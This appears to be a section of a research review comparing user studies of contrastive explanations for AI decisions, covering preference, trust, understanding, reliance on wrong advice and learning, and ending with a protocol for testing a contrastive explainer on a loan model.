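A short questionnaire can measure preference and felt understanding, because both are opinions. Measuring the other four outcomes requires a task with right and wrong answers. Someone can like an explanation, feel that they understand it, and still make worse decisions because of it.

### Preference

In Robeer's experiment with 121 people, contrastive explanations made participants more willing to act on a decision. Participants also said these explanations were easier to understand, more informative and closer to how they would make the decision themselves. Robeer calls contrastive explanations more persuasive, which is an advantage only when the decision is right. Willingness to act was a stated intention, so this result can't show what participants would have done or whether they understood the model.

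People may also have preferred short explanations rather than contrastive ones. In Robeer's computational tests, the contrastive explanations were much shorter than the non-contrastive ones. If that was also true in the experiment, its results can't show which of the two qualities people preferred.

A larger survey found that people often prefer the long version. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, analysed answers from 698 people in the United States. Each person read one of six scenarios about a decision by an AI system and ranked six explanations of it. When the decision was to refuse a loan, four of the explanations were:

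- **Complete:** a list of every factor, from the applicant's credit score to her rent.
- **Counterfactual:** she could have had the loan with a job and an income above $40,000.
- **Contrast with another person:** she has no job or income, while an approved customer had both.
- **Contrast with the past:** two years ago she had a job and got a loan.

The other two compared her with a similar customer who was also refused. Across all scenarios, people ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, clarity, usefulness, trust and overall preference. They ranked the counterfactual, the closest of the six to a foil tree's output, second to last for detail and clarity.

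The loan refusal was an exception, as people liked the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer best. For a worrying medical diagnosis and a travel delay, contrasts did about as well as the complete explanation. All three outcomes are unwelcome, which fits Maruf et al.'s finding that people especially value contrastive explanations when they had expected a different outcome.

However, the rankings may partly reflect whether an explanation agreed with what people already believed. In their comments, 135 people justified their ranking by naming a factor they considered important or irrelevant. For the loan, they often named employment and income, the two factors that the short explanations mentioned. Ahn and colleagues wrote the scenarios with advice from experts and didn't base them on a working model, so the rankings can't show whether people prefer true explanations. If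 a bank's model refused people for some less obvious reason, they might like its contrastive explanations much less.

Methods that add a real example may also put some people off. In their comments, fourteen people said they disliked being compared with others at all, and some pointed out that everyone's circumstances are different.

Winikoff analysed answers from a smaller sample of 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive explanations and a third saw none. At the end, everybody compared the full and contrastive versions. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two.

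Trust gave a more consistent result. On a five-point scale, the median scores were:

| System | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.50 |

The contrastive group trusted both systems significantly more than the group with full explanations did, but not significantly more than the group with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Full explanations may therefore have lowered trust more than contrastive ones raised it.

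Winikoff measured trust twice, with a short question and a longer set of questions, and excluded 27 people whose two scores disagreed. They were about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks. Excluding them is a problem because it depends on their trust scores, the outcome he was comparing. He also describes the systems as trustworthy, so higher trust was appropriate. The study can't show whether contrastive explanations would have raised trust as much in a system that made mistakes.

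### Felt and measured understanding

People don't always find contrastive explanations simple, although they are meant to be. *Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024) describes an experiment with 762 people that compared "why not" explanations with comparative "why" explanations and with no explanation. People thought the "why not" explanations were more complex but scored higher on factual understanding after reading them. Judging the explanations only by how complex they seemed might have led to choosing the less effective kind.

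Two experiments on insulin advice measured both kinds of understanding in more detail. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) invented a system that tells people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Jasper van der Waa, the lead author, also introduced FOILTREE. The participants did not have diabetes and had to imagine that they did.

Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group received a contrastive rule, which gave the threshold at which the advice would change. A second group received two examples: a similar past situation where the same advice had been right, and a different one where the other advice had been right. A third group received only the advice.

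In the experiment on understanding, 45 people went through 18 situations with the system's advice and then 30 new ones without it. For each new situation, they had to predict the advice and name the factor that decided it. The results for the group with rules were:

| Measure | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | significantly better |
| Predicting the advice | no significant difference |
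| Felt understanding | significantly higher |

The examples made no significant difference to any of the three.

People can name the factor behind the advice without being able to predict the advice. Someone who has read several rules about temperature knows that temperature matters, but to predict the advice they also have to remember the threshold and know what happens when another factor favors different advice. Participants told van der Waa and colleagues that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule existed. A foil tree has the same limitation, because it gives the conditions for one case and no reason for them.

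The task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. Even without explanations, people named the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most people would probably guess that exercise and poor sleep affect the dose.

How well people thought they understood had almost no correlation with how often they predicted correctly (−0.007), and only a weak, non-significant correlation with whether they named the right factor (0.19). Rules made people more confident in their understanding without improving their predictions, which could be dangerous for someone deciding on a real dose.

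With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly one standard deviation. It found no significant difference in predictions, which is weak evidence that rules don't help at all and stronger evidence that they don't help a great deal.

Winikoff also asked people how well they understood the system. Contrastive explanations led to higher scores than full ones in only one scenario out of six, with a p-value of 0.041. If the type of explanation made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), so this is weak evidence of an effect.

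### Following advice that is wrong

In the other insulin experiment, the system used some wrong thresholds, so only 66.7% of its advice was right. For example, the correct rule called for more insulin above 26 °C, but the system used a threshold of 31 °C. Another 45 people made decisions in 18 situations and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice and explanations, but without feedback.

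Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's decisions. Rules should have helped in principle, because someone who had learned that 28 °C calls for more insulin could read that the system's threshold was 31 °C and reject its advice. Both types of explanation made people follow the advice more often. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) and marginal for rules (p = 0.049), and the result for rules depends on leaving out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time.

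Following advice more often is not the same as overreliance, because the count includes good advice. Suppose that 20 of the 30 pieces of advice are right and 10 are wrong, and that two people each follow 24 of them:

| Person | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 26 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 14 |

Person A and Person B have followed the system's advice equally often, but Person A trusts the system sensibly, while Person B accepts every mistake and rejects some of the good advice.

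When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so we can work out overreliance from the other two figures:

wrong advice followed = (advice followed − correct decisions + 10) / 2.

For person B, this is (24 − 14 + 10)/2 = 10. Applied to the insulin study, the formula implies that if explanations made people follow four more pieces of advice without changing the number of correct decisions, two of the four must have been wrong. If correct decisions also rose by four, overreliance would not have changed. Van der Waa and colleagues found small gains in correct decisions that were not significant. Their conclusion that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong is therefore plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had counted right and wrong advice separately.

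These experiments tested rules that the researchers wrote by hand, not rules generated by FOILTREE. Each rule correctly described the invented system and named a relevant factor. The system could give only two kinds of advice, so the foil was never in doubt. These conditions were close to the best case for a contrastive rule. A real foil tree can get the threshold or the foil wrong, which is unlikely to improve people's decisions.

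### Getting a refusal reversed

Loan applicants need a different skill, which is finding a change that will get them approved. In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021) tested people on this. They trained a neural network on lending records, showed people three applications the network had refused, and asked them to make the smallest changes that would get each one accepted. Some people saw one or three counterfactuals, which the paper calls contrastive explanations. Others saw how much each feature had contributed, according to LIME or SHAP, and a control group saw only the application.

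| Explanation | Successful edits | Rating for "satisfying" (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual, from opt-aiNet | 19 of 30 (63%) | 3.59 |
| One counterfactual, from DiCE | 16 of 27 (59%) | 3.36 |
| Three counterfactuals, from opt-aiNet | 20 of 30 (67%) | 4.27 |
| Three counterfactuals, from DiCE | 19 of 30 (63%) | 4.34 |
| Contributions, as a bar chart | 41 of 63 (65%) | 4.00 |
| Contributions, as text | 38 of 60 (63%) | 4.08 |
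| None | 40 of 60 (67%) | 3.47 |

The group with no explanation did as well as any other. This is surprising, because copying the counterfactual into the application would have worked every time, but evidently many people didn't do that. People found three counterfactuals more satisfying than one, but weren't significantly more successful with them.

The explanations did affect how much people changed. The model accepted applications with a score of at least 0.5, and people who had seen counterfactuals ended up closer to that score than the others did. Forrest and colleagues suggest that most people already know that a higher income and a better credit grade help, so they can get an application accepted by improving it a lot. But they don't know how much is enough. Both a counterfactual and a threshold from a foil tree provide that information. A real applicant would benefit considerably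 from needing $8,000 more instead of $20,000 more, but the success rate doesn't reflect this.

The study was small. The seven totals probably count edits by about 100 people rather than 300 participants, since each participant edited three applications and every total is a multiple of three. Even if we treat every edit as independent, the comparison between three opt-aiNet counterfactuals and no explanation has a margin of error of about ±21 percentage points.

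### Learning to decide without the system

The best evidence in favour of contrastive explanations concerns learning. Buçinca and colleagues gave 628 people their task of choosing exercises for fictional characters. Everyone first made five choices alone, then 14 with some form of support, then five more alone. A kinesiology expert's judgements determined which choices counted as correct. The learning score is the share of correct choices in the last five, adjusted for how well each person did in the first five:

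| Support during the 14 middle choices | Learning score | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 0.47 | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.43 | 59% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 0.41 | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 58% |
| No AI | 0.32 | – |

The one-sided explanation gave all the reasons for the AI's suggestion without mentioning an alternative. People who saw a contrast with a predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw the one-sided version. The difference was 0.08, or 0.4 of a question out of five. That is modest, but they practiced on only 14 choices.

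It is less clear how much of this gain came from a well-chosen foil. The difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and the predicted foil was not significantly better than the person's own choice. Contrasting the suggestion with that choice did not lead to significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation did, even though the person's own choice should be the ideal foil, since nobody has to guess it. This may be partly because these participants had to commit to a choice before they received any help.

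The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable than the comparisons between kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues removed people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI support. This may have made those groups look better than they were.

Learning more did not protect people from bad suggestions. The simulated AI was right in 71.4% of cases, and all four groups with AI support followed more than half of its wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Accuracy over all 14 choices was between 56% and 58% for people given the one-sided explanation or a contrast with a predicted or personal foil. People would have done better by accepting every suggestion. These figures imply that people accepted about 73% of the right suggestions, so they could tell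 good advice from bad to some extent, but not well.

The choice of foil may explain why contrasts did not reduce overreliance. When the simulated AI was wrong, it suggested the mistake that people were most likely to make, and the foil was the next most likely mistake. The explanation therefore compared a poor exercise with a worse one, which made the poor one look good. The experiment did not test foils that were the correct answer. Such foils would be common in practice, because when a model gets a case wrong, the correct class often ranks second.

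Asking people to decide first did not help either, although earlier studies had found that it reduces overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the contrastive explanation gave reasons directly against the person's own choice, which made it more persuasive.

People's feelings were again a poor measure of how much the explanations helped them. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned, and people who felt more connected to the AI, on a measure that included trust, followed more of its wrong suggestions. Among people who saw a predicted foil, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking learned more than those who scored low, with learning scores of 0.52 and 0.42.

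The experiment tested explanations that a language model wrote from a list of differences. The participants were online workers who took the final test straight after practising. The experiment can't show whether the learning lasts, whether doctors or loan officers would learn the same way, or whether a list of thresholds from a foil tree would teach people as much as a paragraph about exercise.

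### Contrast or brevity?

Miller expected contrastive explanations to work because people explain things to each other that way. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this idea by asking people to explain the occupation labels on 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some people highlighted the words that showed why a person was, say, a surgeon, while others highlighted those that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician.

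People highlighted four words on average when asked the contrastive question and eight when asked the plain one. In one surgeon's biography, people who got the plain question highlighted "medical degree". As the theory predicts, people who got the contrastive question did not, since a physician has one too.

But the contrast did not lead people to pick very different words, and the contrastive answers look much like shortened versions of the plain ones. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between the two questions ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, about the same as between people who had answered the same question. These values are close to the highest possible for lists of such different lengths. For example, if a biography has 60 words and all four words in the contrastive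 answer are among the eight in the plain answer, kappa is only 0.63.

The same was true of explanations computed from language models. Contrastive and plain versions agreed about equally well with people's highlights. For film reviews, which were labelled either positive or negative, the two versions were almost identical, as one would expect when there is only one possible foil.

Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain in a contrastive way. Their method favors this conclusion, though, because people can only highlight words that are in the text. For example, part of the reason for calling someone a nurse rather than a physician may be that the biography never mentions a medical degree. The study also looks at how people justify a label they have been given, so it can't show which explanations help them use a system.

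If a contrast mainly makes an explanation shorter, an equally short explanation without a foil might work just as well. None of the experiments on preference, trust or learning described here compared the two.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Explanations can't add much where people already do well, as with the insulin factors (nearly 70% correct without help) and the loan applications (67%). In the exercise task, people were correct about 31% of the time without help. The explanations there also contained facts about exercise that people could reuse, while a loan model's thresholds are much less useful outside the bank that uses it.

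The choice of foil matters too, but most of these studies did not vary it. The insulin and loan tasks had only two outputs, so the foil was always the other output. Winikoff used one fixed foil in each scenario, which may not have been the one people had in mind. Only Buçinca and colleagues compared different sources of foils in the same task, and in that task even a random foil was usually sensible.

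Whether contrastive explanations appear to help can also depend on the comparison group. In Winikoff's study, they compared well with full explanations but were not clearly better than no explanation. In the exercise task, people who were given a contrast with their own choice learned significantly more than people who had no AI, but not significantly more than people who were given a one-sided explanation.

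Most of all, the studies measured different outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while harming another. The clearest example is a persuasive explanation, which can increase people's trust and willingness to act but also make them follow wrong advice more often. Robeer's positive result and the worrying one from the insulin study could therefore both be correct descriptions of the same effect.

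### A protocol for testing a contrastive explainer

The following steps would avoid most of these problems. The example is a bank that wants to test FOILTREE on a model that approves, refers or refuses loans.

1. **Choose one main outcome in advance.** For applicants, it could be the share who can find a change that gets the loan approved, along with the size of that change. For loan officers, it could be the number of correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of how the explanation is supposed to produce the outcome, so that a failure shows which assumption was wrong.

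2. **Use the explainer's real output.** Explanations written by hand leave out its mistakes. Run each explanation through the model first and record whether it is valid. A further group could see corrected versions, which would show how much harm the errors do.

3. **Vary the foil.** Keep all three outputs, and compare the foil the user asks for with the default runner-up. Since asking for a foil can itself change how people respond, some people in the runner-up group should also state their foil before they see the explanation.

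4. **Separate contrast from length.** Include a group with no explanation, a group with the full list of conditions, and a group with a plain explanation that has as many conditions as the contrastive one.

5. **Test people before and after.** Give them some cases without help, then cases with explanations, then new cases without help. Ask them to predict the model's output as well as to make their own decisions.

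6. **Include wrong advice and count it separately.** Report the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they follow. In some of the cases with wrong advice, the foil should be the correct answer.

7. **Ask for opinions too, but don't substitute them for results.** Ratings show whether people would be willing to use the explanations. Ask for them after the tasks, so that the questions don't draw attention to the explanations.

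8. **Recruit enough people.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

   n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

   people. The advantage of a predicted foil over a one-sided explanation in the exercise study was 0.35 standard deviations, which requires about 128 people per group. Its advantage over a random foil was 0.26, which requires about 232, and the two groups in that comparison had roughly 135 each.

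9. **Apply the same exclusion rules to every group.** Write them down beforehand, and don't base them on the outcome.

10. **Repeat the test later with the intended users.** Online workers can show whether an idea is promising. A bank should then test real applicants or loan officers, and test them again after a few weeks to see whether they still remember what the explanations taught them.
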